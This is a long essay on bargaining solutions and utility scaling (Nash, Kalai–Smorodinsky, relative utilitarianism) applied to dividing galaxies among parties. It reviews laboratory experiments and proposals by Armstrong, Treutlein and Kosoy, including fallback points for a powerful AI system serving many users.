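In *Social Choice and Individual Values*, Arrow called scaling from worst to best "extremely unsatisfactory", because adding an option that nobody would choose can change the result. Suppose Ada and Ben have linear values, and someone points out a possible disaster that would be worth 0 to Ada and −1 to Ben. Ben's utility now ranges over two units instead of one, so each galaxy adds half as much to his scaled utility. Every way of dividing the galaxies used to give the same total, but now the total is highest when Ada gets them all.

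Gonczarowski and Segev avoid this by scaling each utility from its lowest to its highest value among Pareto efficient outcomes only. The disaster isn't efficient, so it doesn't affect the scale. They derive this scale from six axioms and measure an outcome's inefficiency by how far its average scaled utility falls below the largest possible average.

When every party wants everything, the efficient outcomes range from one party having it all to another having it all, so the scale is the same as before and the tie remains. Every full division then has an inefficiency of zero, including the one in which Ada owns the universe, which is sensible for a measure of waste. Gonczarowski and Segev say they want to measure the overall loss and leave its distribution aside, so their measure isn't meant to assess whether it is fair for Ada to own everything.

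Their scale changes the result under the law that limits Ben to 60%. With two parties, efficient outcomes give Ada between 40% and 100% and Ben between 0 and 60%, so their ranges are equal and Ben loses the advantage that the limit gave him. But if a third party with linear values and no limit joins, Ada's share can fall to zero in an efficient outcome, so her range is again wider than Ben's and he gets 60%.

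Fleurbaey and Zuber (2021), in *Fair Utilitarianism*, drop the best outcome from the scale, partly because there is none if consumption has no upper limit. They also find it odd that, on the worst-to-best scale, the more risk-averse of two people with the same consumption always counts as better off. They instead choose a poverty line and give everyone's utility the same level and slope there. An extra unit of consumption then counts equally for everyone at the line. If people are risk-averse, anyone below the line has priority over anyone above it, so nobody gets more than the line unless there is enough for everyone to reach it, in which case nobody stays below it.

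This scale would work even if the reachable universe had no limit, but it doesn't remove the tie. With linear values, slopes that are equal at the poverty line are equal everywhere, so again only the total number of galaxies in use matters.

If Ada's values are linear and Ben's are not, Ben gets exactly the poverty line and Ada gets the rest, because his utility curve is as steep as hers at the line and flatter above it. If the line is one star and there are 10²² stars to share, Ben gets one star. If Ada's values also curve slightly, with an exponent of 0.9 to Ben's 0.5, he gets about 25,000 stars. With the same exponents, scaling from worst to best would give him 29% of the stars.

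Fleurbaey and Zuber designed their scale for societies in which many people live near the poverty line, and its priorities make sense there. For shares far above the line, small differences between the parties' curves build up until the less cautious party gets almost everything.

### Pretending to be content

All of these scales require someone to know the parties' utility curves. Sobel (2001), in *Manipulation of preferences and relative utilitarianism*, asks what happens if the parties report their own curves and can lie. Relative utilitarianism is used to divide one or more goods based on these reports, and no reported curve may get steeper as the party receives more. Sobel shows that the parties can end up with the division that a certain kind of market would produce if everyone had the same budget and acted on their true preferences, and that no party can then gain by changing its report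 alone. He also gives conditions under which no other outcome is stable in this way, leaving aside randomized reports.

With one resource that everyone wants more of, equal budgets buy equal shares, and lying about utilities leads to the same split. If Ada honestly reports linear values, Ben can claim to value his first 99% of the galaxies very slightly more than the rest, and the rule gives him 99%. Ada can protect herself by claiming that half the universe would satisfy her almost completely. Her reported utility then rises with a slope of almost 2 until she has half. To take galaxies out of that half, Ben would have to report a curve that is at least as steep when his own share is above half. But a curve that starts at 0, never exceeds 1 and never gets steeper has a slope of at most 1/t at a share of t, which is less than 2 when t is above half.

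Ben can protect his half in the same way. In a group of n, each party can secure practically a 1/n share by pretending that this much would almost satisfy it. Under the proportional rule for bankruptcies, by contrast, a party gained by exaggerating what it wanted.

With several resources, the parties can do better than splitting each one equally. A party that needs its matter in one place could spend its budget on nearby galaxies, and one that doesn't mind distance could buy more galaxies farther away. With a single resource, the parties' true utility curves no longer affect the division if both report strategically. Honest reports would give the Ben who is nearly satisfied by 1% of the galaxies just that 1%. When he and Ada both report strategically, he gets about half, but the extra galaxies add very little to his utility.

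## Experiments on dividing a prize that either side could take whole

Utility curves are hard to observe and easy to misreport, but almost everyone's curve is close to a straight line over a single dollar. Two people who must agree on how to divide a dollar are therefore in nearly the same position as Ada and Ben with linear values.

### A dollar with a 60-cent limit

In *Two-person bargaining*, Nydegger and Owen (1974) paired up 60 male undergraduates from a large urban university. They paid each student a dollar for taking part and offered each pair more money if the two could agree on how to divide it. Ten pairs divided a dollar with no restrictions. Another ten divided a dollar when one player could receive at most 60 cents, a limit equivalent to the law that restricts Ben to 60% of the galaxies. The last ten pairs divided 60 poker chips, worth 1 cent each to one player and 2 cents each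 to the other.

Within each group, all ten pairs made the same agreement. The table gives the payoffs in cents.

| Task | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky | What every pair did |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dollar, no limit | 50 and 50 | 50 and 50 | 50 and 50 |
| A dollar, second player limited to 60 | 50 and 50 | 62.5 and 37.5 | 50 and 50 |
| 60 chips, worth 1 cent and 2 cents | 30 and 60 | 30 and 60 | 40 and 40 |

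The limit did not change how the pairs divided the money, as Nash's axiom of independence of irrelevant alternatives requires. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution would have given the limited player 12.5 cents less. Maximizing the sum of the players' utilities, each scaled from that player's worst outcome to their best, would have given the limited player the full 60 cents. No pair chose either division.

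The results with chips contradicted both classical rules. Doubling the value of one player's chips only changes the unit of that player's payoff, so both rules give each player 30 chips. The students gave 40 chips to the player whose chips were worth less, although this reduced their combined winnings from 90 cents to 80. The egalitarian rule, which equalizes gains without scaling them first, fits all three results. Nydegger and Owen conclude that people compare their gains with each other's whenever they can. They also warn that the study neither fully confirms nor refutes any of the axioms.

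### Bargaining through a computer

Perfect agreement among ten pairs is suspicious, and it may have resulted from bargaining face to face. *Scale Changes and Shared Information in Bargaining* (Roth and Malouf, 1982) reports two experiments in which students bargained anonymously through computer terminals.

In the earlier experiment, players divided lottery tickets, each giving a 1% chance of winning a money prize. A player with 40% of the tickets has, by definition, a utility of 0.4 on a scale from 0 (no prize) to 1 (the prize), however that player feels about money. When the prizes were equal and one player could hold at most 60% of the tickets, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution predicted a gap of 25 percentage points between the players, but the average gap was below 2 points. In the later experiment, players divided 100 chips of equal value under the same limit, and the average gap was again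 below 2 chips.

Another game had only 90 tickets, and one player could hold at most 40 of them. The Nash solution gives the players 50 and 40, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives them about 62 and 28. Ten of the 19 pairs chose 50 and 40, four failed to agree, and the pair that came closest to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution chose 59 and 31. In a companion game, one player could have up to 60 tickets and the other up to 30, and both could get their maximum at once. Seventeen of 19 pairs took both maximums and so, as with Imai's rule in Cleo's problem, wasted nothing just to keep the shares equal.

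How the players divided the tickets depended a lot on whether they knew each other's prizes. In one game, the prize was $1.25 for one player and $3.75 for the other. When both knew this, the player with the smaller prize got about 35 percentage points more of the tickets on average. A 50-point gap would have equalized their expected winnings. When each knew only their own prize, they divided the tickets almost equally.

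A further game with chips shows that players who split tickets equally weren't following Nash's axioms. Each chip given to the second player cost the first player two, so the first could get at most 150 chips and the second at most 75. Both classical rules give them 75 and 37.5. Players who didn't know the value of each other's chips mostly took 50 each. Players seem to have equalized whatever both could see and count, which was money if they knew both values and chips if they didn't.

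More recently, Navarro and Veszteg (2020) reported similar results in *On the empirical validity of axioms in unstructured bargaining*. They found support for efficiency, symmetry, independence of irrelevant alternatives and monotonicity, but not for scale invariance. In a significant fraction of agreements, participants divided the money equally in very unequal circumstances, even when this left someone with less than they would have had without a deal, or less than their average payoff from a coin toss between the two best outcomes.

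### Buyers who are short of money

In arguing for the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, Steinerberger writes that there is some experimental evidence that people prefer something closer to it, and cites *Bargaining Under Liquidity Constraints* (2023), a laboratory study of buyers and sellers by Duffy, Lebeau and Puzzello. But they didn't test that solution. They compared the Nash solution with the proportional solution that Kalai alone proposed in 1977, which keeps the parties' gains in a fixed ratio, ignores their best outcomes, and is the egalitarian rule when the weights are equal. They left out the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution because it responds to the conditions they varied in much the same way as the Nash solution.

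In the experiment, 150 students at the University of California, Irvine, bargained for 30 rounds each. A buyer and a seller had to agree on how much the seller would produce and how many tokens the buyer would pay. Buyers in one group had more tokens than they could need, so either side could gain up to 103 points. Buyers in the other two groups had only 60 or 30 tokens, which lowered the seller's maximum gain far more than the buyer's. With 30 tokens, the seller could gain at most 29 points, while the buyer could still gain up to 94.

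The results show what people do when one side's best outcome shrinks. The Kalai–Smorodinsky figures follow from the payoff functions that Duffy and colleagues used.

| Buyer's tokens | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky | Kalai's proportional solution | Buyer's actual share of the joint gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 315 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60 | 64% | 65% | 50% | 50% |
| 30 | 74% | 76% | 50% | 52% |

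So the study is evidence against the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution as a description of behaviour. Kalai's name on both rules may explain the mix-up.

Duffy and colleagues also infer from the bargaining records that equal shares needn't come from a desire for fairness, since the players reached them by haggling. Buyers who made the first offer asked on average for about 9 percentage points more of the joint gain than they ended up with, and sellers also opened with offers that favoured themselves. This fits the idea that equal shares depend on each side's power to refuse. Duffy and colleagues also describe a 2019 experiment by Galeotti and colleagues, though, in which a substantial proportion of people chose an unequal division with a larger total over an equal one that was also efficient.

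### Grapefruit, vitamins and tastes

People may judge a division between strangers differently from one in which their own money is at stake. In *On Dividing Justly*, Yaari and Bar-Hillel (1984) asked how to divide 12 grapefruit and 12 avocados justly between two people, Jones and Smith. Most respondents were young applicants to the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, who answered the question at the end of their entrance examination. Each respondent got one version of the question and chose from a short list of divisions.

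In the first version, both men want the fruit only for a vitamin. Jones's body gets 100 milligrams from a grapefruit and nothing from an avocado, while Smith's gets 50 from either. Each man's best outcome is to have all the fruit, which would give him 1,200 milligrams. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives Jones 8 grapefruit and Smith the rest, so that each gets 800 milligrams, or two thirds of his best outcome. Of 163 respondents, 82% chose this division. Only 2% gave Jones all the grapefruit and Smith all the avocados, the division given by both the Nash solution and maximizing the sum of utilities, whether or not the utilities are scaled.

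This looks like strong support for equal fractions of the ideal, but the division also gives Jones and Smith equal amounts of vitamins. The next versions separate these two principles. If Smith's body gets only 20 milligrams from each fruit, his best outcome falls by the same proportion as his intake, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution still gives Jones 8 grapefruit. Equalizing the vitamins now requires giving Jones only 4. In two other versions, Jones and Smith differ in taste rather than need, and the numbers are the most each would pay for a pound of fruit.

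| Version | Equal fractions of ideal | Equal benefit | Nash and sum of utilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need, Smith gets 50 mg | 82% | same division | 2% |
| Need, Smith gets 20 mg | 7% | 82% | 3% |
| Need, Smith gets 9.1 mg | 6% | 38% | 12% |
| Taste, Smith would pay 50 cents | 28% | same division | 35% |
| Taste, Smith would pay 20 cents | 28% | 6% | 47% |

When the fruit met a need, respondents mostly compensated Smith for his poor metabolism. The scaled rules can't compensate him, because the scaling removes the difference between 50 and 20 milligrams. When the fruit was a matter of taste, few respondents compensated Smith for caring less, and the most popular answer gave each fruit to whoever would pay more for it. In each of these five versions, no more than 17% of respondents chose to halve both kinds of fruit.

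Yaari and Bar-Hillel also tested the assumption that a rule can be based on utilities alone. They wrote another vitamin problem with the same feasible set of utilities as the first, but now Smith has no use for grapefruit, and Jones needs some avocado to absorb the vitamin in grapefruit. Any rule based only on utilities must choose the same point in both problems, but the share of respondents who chose 800 units for each man fell from 82% to 37%. Another 38% chose to give Jones all the grapefruit and split the avocados, the only fruit both men want, equally. These respondents apparently cared about who had a use for each fruit, even when the utilities were the same.

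### Multiplying or adding

In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) compared the product of utilities with their sum more directly. They asked adults in the United States to pick the "best compromise" among three health proposals affecting three groups of equal size. In one example, the first proposal cuts the cost of a medical visit by $51 for one group and by $1 for the other two. The second cuts it by $1 for the first group and by $101 for each of the others, and the third cuts it by $51 for everyone. The second proposal has the largest sum (203, against 153 for the third), but the third has by far the largest product.

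In scenarios where the two rules disagreed, people who saw only the numbers chose the proposal favoured by the product rule in 116 of 216 answers and the one favoured by the sum rule in 37. With charts, they chose the product rule's proposal in 145 to 165 of 216 answers, depending on the charts, and the sum rule's in 24 to 38. People probably needed the charts, because without them they picked the proposal that both rules favoured in only 56 of 132 answers, not far above the third expected from guessing.

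The product rule also did better than both a rule that helps only the worst-off group and a sum with a penalty for inequality. But Moore and colleagues didn't test the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, and their example couldn't distinguish it from the product. If we scale each group's benefit from 0 at its worst proposal to 1 at its best, the third proposal gives the groups 1, 0.5 and 0.5, and the second gives them 0, 1 and 1. The scaled sums tie at 2, but the third proposal has the higher minimum. The word "compromise" may also have nudged people toward the middle option.

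The study gave language models the same scenarios, with written instructions instead of charts. The best model, a 2023 version of GPT-4, preferred the product to the sum even more strongly than people did. It was less reliable when the two rules agreed. In those cases, within the main set of scenarios, it chose the shared answer more often than chance only if the instructions described how to calculate the product and not the sum. Claude 3 did about as well, and smaller models gave answers closer to chance. These models are several generations old, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

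### From dollars to galaxies

Almost every bargaining rule predicts an equal split of an unrestricted dollar. Experiments that lower one side's best outcome are better at distinguishing between the rules, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution predicted their results poorly. If people divided galaxies the way they divided cents in these experiments, the law that limits Ben to 60% would not reduce his share.

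But the number of dollars a person gets is also a rough measure of how much good they do that person, which isn't true of galaxies. An equal split of money could therefore correspond to equal numbers of galaxies or to equal satisfaction, and these are very different divisions if Ben is easily satisfied. Experiments with small sums can't show which division people would prefer, because nobody is nearly satisfied by the first cent of a dollar. The fruit survey suggests that the answer would depend on whether Ada's wish for more counts as a need or a taste, and it isn't obvious which of these a wish for 20 billion galaxies is.

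The stakes in these experiments were also very small. A student who held out for an equal split risked losing 50 cents. Someone who risks losing every galaxy might settle for much less than half, or might care much more about being treated as an equal. Paying players in lottery tickets corrects for the curvature of their utility for money, but not for the small size of the prize.

Yaari and Bar-Hillel think a theory of justice has to be tested against popular judgements, though they accept that a good enough theory may eventually override some of them. Their respondents agreed less when equality meant giving up more total benefit. When a grapefruit did 11 times as much for Jones as for Smith, support for equal benefit fell from 82% to 38%, and Yaari and Bar-Hillel expected it to disappear if the ratio grew further. In the example with ten rivals, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives Ben only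 two galaxies, although a third would raise his fraction of ideal about 900 million times as much as it would raise a rival's. Few of the respondents would probably have limited him to two, but the survey didn't test ratios close to that.

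## 2013 to 2023: bargaining over galaxies and universes

A party that already controls most of the galaxies is unlikely to accept a rule that gives its power no weight. Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, tried in 2013 to make power part of the scale for utility. In *Gains from trade* he imagines a republic that spans a galaxy and a slug that owns one leaf at most. Relative utilitarianism would devote a sizeable part of the galaxy's production to the slug, and the republic would never agree to that.

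### Scaling by what the other side controls

Armstrong's rule instead measures each party's gains on a scale where no deal is 0 and complete control of the other party's decisions is 1, and the parties choose the outcome with the largest sum of gains. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution with unlimited ideals uses the same scale but chooses the outcome differently. The republic can gain only a leaf, so that leaf counts as 1. A leaf counts for almost nothing on the slug's scale, because the slug has a galaxy to gain.

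The rule can leave one party with nothing when both want galaxies and value them linearly. Suppose again that Ada would have 20% of the galaxies without an agreement, Ben would have 10%, and the rest would go to waste. Ada can gain at most 80% of the galaxies and Ben 90%, so each galaxy adds slightly more to her scaled utility than to his. The sum of their scaled utilities is therefore largest when Ada gets everything, including the 10% that Ben could have kept by refusing. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution would give him 45% or 47%, depending on how we define the ideals.

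Any lead is enough to win everything, so if Alice has 51 galaxies and Carol has 49, Alice gets all 100. One reader of the essay pointed this out, and another noticed that it could make Alice turn down a gift. If someone offered one galaxy to Alice and five to Carol, Alice would have 52 and Carol 54, and the rule would give all 106 to Carol.

### The advantage of having little to gain

The earlier example of Alice and Bob, who each own one unit of a resource, shows that wealth isn't the only advantage under this rule. Bob gains 0.1 of utility by taking 0.9 of Alice's unit. That is the most he could ever gain, so it counts as 1. Her loss counts as 0.9, so he gets the 0.9 of a unit. Moving Bob's unit to Alice instead would count as 1 for her and −10 for him.

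Alice could have kept her whole unit by walking away. Armstrong agreed that the calculation seemed correct but replied that a different utility curve could favour Alice instead. If her utility were linear up to 1.05 units and then jumped to 2, the rule would give her 1.05 units and Bob 0.95. Her gain would count as 1, and Bob's loss of 0.05 would count as only 0.5. In Armstrong's view, Bob has the advantage because his best outcome is low, and diminishing returns matter only because they lower it.

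That reply shows that the rule has no fixed bias toward Bob, but it doesn't make Alice's loss easier to accept. It also suggests that parties would benefit from caring very little about anything they don't already control.

The rule does limit each party's loss to the utility it could have gained, because the sum can't fall below 0 (making no deal is always possible) and neither party can gain more than 1. This protects the republic, which risks at most the equivalent of a leaf, but not Ben, who could have gained 90% of the universe and so can lose all of his 10%.

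### Does the rule pay on average?

*Gains from trade* defends these losses with an argument about parties who don't yet know whom they will meet. Suppose a party is equally likely to face a given bargain from either side. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives it the same scaled gain, h, from either side. Armstrong's rule gives it x from one side and y from the other, and x + y is at least 2h because the rule maximizes the sum. Armstrong also considers restricting the rule to outcomes that leave both parties at least as well off as no deal, but argues that this would lower everyone's average.

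The weak point, as a reader objected, is that x and y are on different scales. Suppose Alice has ten galaxies, values every galaxy equally, and is equally likely to meet someone with one galaxy or someone with eleven. In the first case she takes the other party's galaxy, which counts as 1 because it was all she could gain. In the second she loses all ten of hers, which counts as −10/11, or about −0.91, because the loss is divided by the eleven she could have gained. The scaled numbers average slightly above zero, but she loses 4.5 galaxies on average.

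Armstrong granted that Alice would prefer the Nash or Kalai–Smorodinsky solution in a case much like this one. He thought such cases were rare, because real parties value many different things and usually have diminishing returns. That may be a fair defence for ordinary trade, but it doesn't help when every party wants the whole universe and values it linearly. The rule then only moves galaxies from one party to another, so the average gain over all parties is zero.

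Treutlein adds that the argument doesn't single out Armstrong's rule, because every efficient outcome maximizes some weighted sum of utilities. If parties are unsure whom they will meet, we can apply the Nash solution to each one's expected utility over all the possible encounters. The parties would then still get the benefit of averaging, and none would expect to lose.

### Civilizations that each have their own galaxies

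In Treutlein's own problem, each distant civilization controls the galaxies around it and can use some of them for another's aims in the hope that the other is doing the same. Each therefore has something even without a deal, and would do best if every civilization served its aims alone. If they all have linear values and the same opportunities, they have nothing to gain from trade, because an extra galaxy for one aim is always one less for another.

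In a worked example, Treutlein gives the first civilization 10 units of resources and linear values. The second has 5 units and diminishing returns in each place, so it gets more from spending a little in both places than a lot in one. He calculates the Nash solution. The table shows the results of the other two rules for the same utilities, using limited ideals for the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution.

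| Rule | Units spent on the second civilization's aim | First civilization's utility | Second civilization's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deal | 5 | 10 | 3.16 |
| Nash | 3.69 | 11.31 | 3.84 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 3.70 | 11.30 | 3.85 |
| Armstrong's rule | 1.25 | 13.75 | 2.24 |

The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions give nearly the same outcome, and both civilizations gain. Armstrong's rule leaves the second civilization with less than it would have had alone. Treutlein considers this disqualifying, because a civilization that expects to lose won't take part and nobody can force it to.

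He has the same objection to scaling utilities by their variance, which others have proposed for distant cooperation. In his example, one party can give up 1 unit of utility to provide 3 to the other, but the second party has nothing useful to offer in return. The two utilities have equal variance, so maximizing the scaled sum requires the first party to make the sacrifice. He suspects that any method that fixes the scales first and derives the outcome from them will have a similar problem.

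### Treutlein's case against the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution

That leaves the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions, and Treutlein prefers Nash. Supporters of Kalai–Smorodinsky consider it fairer because it gives more to a party whose best outcome is better, but he rejects this idea of fairness. He thinks a fair bargain between two parties splits the gains equally or according to their power, and that an equal split makes sense only if they have a common currency that is worth the same to both. Galaxies are close to being such a currency for parties with linear values, but for those parties the two rules usually agree anyway.

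He also thinks civilizations reasoning independently are more likely to settle on the Nash solution, because it has simpler axioms for more than two parties and more support from models of offers and counteroffers. His Google Scholar searches also found over ten times as many papers on it. He admits this may be partly because Nash is famous and published first. The count also reflects only the work of economists on Earth, and other civilizations may differ.

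An axiom by Terje Lensberg seems to provide a better argument for the Nash solution. Under this axiom, if everyone has agreed on an outcome and some parties leave with what they were promised, the others should reach the same result when they bargain again over what remains. For more than two parties, the Nash solution is the only efficient rule that meets this condition and does not depend on the parties' names or the units of their utility.

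Ben's bargain with ten rivals shows what the axiom rules out. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives him only two galaxies. If nine of the rivals then leave with their shares, and Ben and the tenth apply the same rule to the remaining galaxies, Ben gets about 313, because having all of those galaxies is now the tenth rival's best outcome. Under the Nash solution, he gets 368 both before and after the nine leave.

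### Ninety-nine against one

Treutlein's main example has three players, two of whom have the same utility function. Without a deal, these two have a utility of 2 each, since each benefits from what the other does, and the third has 1. Cooperation creates one more unit, which the players can divide between the two aims. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each aim half, so the utilities are (2.5, 2.5, 1.5). Treutlein thinks this is wrong, because if the first two had wanted different things, they would have received a third of the surplus each, or two thirds together.

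The Nash solution gives two thirds to their shared aim, just as it favoured the project that Ada and Dora both supported. He reports the result as roughly (2.7, 2.7, 2.3), but the last number is apparently an error, because a surplus of 1 allows only about (2.67, 2.67, 1.33).

The gap between the rules grows with the number of parties that share an aim. Suppose 99 parties share one linear aim, one party has an incompatible linear aim, and nobody gets anything without an agreement. If the shared aim gets a fraction s of the galaxies, each of the 99 has utility s and the dissenter has utility 1 − s.

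- The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution requires s = 1 − s, so the dissenter gets 50%.
- The Nash solution maximizes s⁹⁹(1 − s), which is largest at s = 0.99, so the dissenter gets 1%.
- Relative utilitarianism maximizes 99s + (1 − s), which is largest at s = 1, so the dissenter gets nothing.

If everyone alive except one person shared an aim, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution would still give the other person's aim 10 billion galaxies, whereas the Nash solution would give it 2.5 galaxies.

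The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each party an equal fraction of its ideal, which divides the universe equally between incompatible aims. Each of n people who want everything therefore gets 1/n of the universe only if no two of them want the same thing done with it, for example because each wants it for their own use.

The rule can be defended using Treutlein's own example. When the first two players want different things, each of the three gets a third of the surplus. When the first two want the same thing, half the surplus goes to it, and both get the full benefit of that half. Neither loses anything by agreeing with the other, and all three are equally close to their ideal. In the 99-to-1 case, the rule likewise gives everyone 0.5, whereas the Nash solution gives 99 people 0.99 and one person 0.01.

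But in another case, 100 parties all have different aims and get 1% each. If 99 of them come to share the same aim, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution raises the remaining party's share from 1% to 50%. It is hard to see why that party should gain so much from an agreement to which it contributed nothing. The Nash solution leaves its share at 1%, so the 99 keep the whole benefit of their agreement.

Relative utilitarianism goes to the other extreme because it fixes each party's scale in advance. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* calls a scaling method individual if one utility function's scale doesn't depend on the others, and collective if it can. It classes Armstrong's method as individual and the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions as collective. In the 99-to-1 case, a weighted sum can favour a division that gives both sides something only if the dissenter counts as much as all the others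 together. No individual method could ensure this, because the dissenter's scale would have to depend on how many others agree.

### One aim or two?

If we divide equally between aims, the shares depend heavily on how we count the aims. Suppose 50 of the 99 come to want something incompatible with what the other 49 want. The table gives the dissenter's share before and after this split, and what it would be if all 100 aims were incompatible.

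| Aims | Kalai–Smorodinsky | Nash | Relative utilitarianism |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 parties share an aim | 50% | 1% | 0 |
| 50 and 49 parties with incompatible aims | 33% | 1% | 0 |
| 100 incompatible aims | 1% | 1% | any share |

Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, the quarrel raises the two factions' combined share from a half to two thirds, but each faction is worse off because it gets only a third of its ideal instead of half. A group could gain by pretending to quarrel, though. If the 99 convinced everyone that each of them wanted galaxies for a different purpose, they would get 99% and could use it all for the aim they share. Under the Nash solution they would gain nothing by pretending, but they could gain by recruiting or inventing more supporters.

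A trivial disagreement shouldn't matter, and it hardly does. Let q be how much a galaxy used for one faction's version of the aim is worth to the other faction, compared with a galaxy used for its own version. If each version gets a share s, both factions have a utility of (1 + q)s, and the dissenter has 1 − 2s. Making these equal gives the dissenter

(1 + q) / (3 + q).

The dissenter gets a third when q = 0 and the versions are incompatible, 49.9% when q = 0.99, and half when q = 1 and the versions are identical. If all 99 parties wanted slightly different versions, each worth 99% as much to the others as their own, the dissenter would still get 49.8%.

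The rule depends only on how much each party values what the others would do, so nobody has to decide whether two similar aims are the same. Finding out those values may be just as hard, though. Parties with rival aims can also value some of the same things, like the million galaxy owners in Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal*.

### Fallbacks for an AI system with many users

The dissenter can claim half the universe only because its refusal would leave everyone with nothing. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, has suggested other disagreement points for a very powerful AI system that has to serve many users. If the users are dividing resources, the disagreement point could be an equal split. Otherwise it could be a lottery in which the system picks a user at random and does whatever is best for that user.

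Either of these fallbacks settles the 99-to-1 case before bargaining starts. An equal partition gives each party 1% of the galaxies, so 99% go to the shared aim. The lottery gives the shared aim a 99% chance of everything, which is worth the same to parties with linear values. Both outcomes are already efficient, so no rule that respects fallbacks can change them, even if it uses the ideal point.

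The two fallbacks lead to very different results for Ada and the Ben who reaches 0.9 of his ideal with 1% of the galaxies. An equal partition gives Ben half the galaxies. He barely needs most of them but would lose a little by giving any up, so the division stays at half each. The lottery leaves both at 0.5, and both would prefer a deal to that risk. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution then gives Ben 9% of the galaxies with unlimited ideals, the same share as if the fallback were nothing, and 5.5% with limited ideals.

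After an equal partition, the ideal point matters only if the parties have something to trade. Suppose Ada's project needs all its matter in one place, so she can use only the nearest 10% of the galaxies, while Ben values all of them equally. If each starts with half of the near galaxies and half of the far ones, both have a utility of 0.5. Ada can trade her far galaxies for near ones. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution with unlimited ideals, she gets 91% of the near galaxies, and both have a utility of 0.91. Under the Nash solution, she gets all of the near galaxies, so her utility is 1 and Ben's is 0.9.

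*Best utility normalisation method to date?* uses the same lottery to set a scale instead of a fallback. Its unit for each utility function is the gap between the function's value under a random dictator and its value under its own best policy. With 99 parties against one, each of the 99 can gain only 0.01 over the lottery, while the dissenter can gain 0.99. If we added utilities on this scale, each of the 99 would count 99 times as much as the dissenter. The dissenter would get nothing, because the lottery protects a minority only if the minority can insist on it as a fallback.

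Even then, it may not be much protection. A randomly chosen user might want to do terrible things to someone else, which would give that person a dreadful fallback. An equal partition avoids this if users can control only their own part, but someone has to enforce the boundaries.

### Bargaining twice

Kosoy has also considered a harsher fallback, in which somebody builds a dangerous system if the users don't agree, and everyone dies. Any agreement must then be at least as good as death for every user, which is a weak guarantee for someone many others hate.

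Suppose a million users are otherwise fully satisfied, but each would lose a thousandth of their ideal if one hated person got everything that person wanted. If that person gets a fraction h of their ideal, each of the million gets 1 − h/1000. The Nash solution sets h at about 0.001, because the million small losses together outweigh one person's gain. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution sets h at about 0.999, because it doesn't count how many people hold the grudge. This same insensitivity to numbers gave a lone dissenter half the universe in the earlier example. Kosoy prefers the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution here for much this reason, although she warns that very unequal best outcomes might upset the result.

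Her two-stage bargain would protect the victim under either rule. In the first stage, the system evaluates outcomes for each user as if everyone else's experiences were exactly what that user wants. A wish to see somebody suffer then has no influence, because the system treats it as already granted. In the second stage, users bargain over their real preferences, with the first agreement as the fallback. They can still make trades that benefit everyone. For example, two users can each agree to remove something from their private world that they don't much need and the other finds disgusting.

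If people mainly want good lives for themselves, the first stage is easy, because good lives take few galaxies and everyone can get close to their ideal at once. The ideal point then hardly constrains anyone. But if users also care about distant galaxies where no user will ever live, the ideal point matters as much as before. Ada may want those galaxies full of happy minds, and Ben may want them left untouched. The first stage doesn't remove either wish, because neither is about another user's experiences. If both values are linear, equal fractions again mean half the galaxies each. Kosoy mentions a stronger version that would ignore such wishes too, but if that version applied to everyone, the first stage would give no reason to prefer one use of the galaxies over another.

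Other objections concern unusual users. Someone who thinks the best possible universe has no people in it can't gain from any agreement, so their fraction of ideal is undefined and their consent is impossible to get. Kosoy would filter out such outliers, but nobody in the discussion had a principled rule for choosing them, and a careless filter might remove altruists who worry about extreme suffering. Another user might want to live through an exact simulation of someone else's pain. Because that pain would be part of the user's own experience, the first stage might not be able to exclude it.

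Users can also lie about how bad the fallback would be for them. If Ada convinces the system that having less than half the galaxies would be worse for her than everyone's death, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution raises her share against Ben from 50% to 67% with unlimited ideals, or 75% with limited ones. If both claim to need at least 60%, no agreement is possible and everyone dies. Kosoy suggests giving each user an AI lawyer so that skilled negotiators have no advantage, but a lawyer has the same reason to exaggerate as its client. A milder fallback would make a failed negotiation less disastrous, so users would probably lie more.

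## Satiated needs, discounted resources and shared aims in a very large future

Most of the hard cases so far involve at least one party that wants the last galaxy as much as the first. Nobody has ever been rich enough to act on that wish, so we have to guess how common it would be among parties with far more resources than anyone has today.

### Aims that need only a sliver

In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) imagine that machines much more capable than people have expanded the economy many times over. Some aims that are expensive today, which they call resource-satiable, would then take up very little of it. For example, an annual income of $40,000 for every person would cost 5% of world output if output grew 50- to 75-fold, or about six doublings.

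In a world that rich, whether the powerful are generous at all matters more than how generous they are. Bostrom and colleagues describe a planner who cares mostly about consumers' taste for meat and only slightly about animals. The planner allows factory farming while the country is poor and starts to discourage it once the country is rich enough. A planner who cared nothing for animals would never discourage it. Bostrom and colleagues call a small guaranteed minimum of generosity epsilon-magnanimity, after the Greek letter mathematicians use for tiny quantities. It covers aims that have a little support and no direct opposition, and that lose out only because resources are short.

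Not every bargaining rule provides this minimum. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution left the easily satisfied Ben with a tenth of his ideal when he bargained with ten rivals with linear utilities, although satisfying him would have taken almost nothing from them.

In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) consider a conflict between ordinary human interests and total utilitarianism, which aims for the largest possible sum of wellbeing. A total utilitarian might give every resource to digital minds that turn it into wellbeing more efficiently than people do. Giving these minds 99.99% of resources and humans 0.01% would be about 99.99% as good as possible by the utilitarian standard, and perhaps more than 90% as good by the human one. Bostrom and Shulman would like to make this compromise more likely and make it less likely that either side gets everything.

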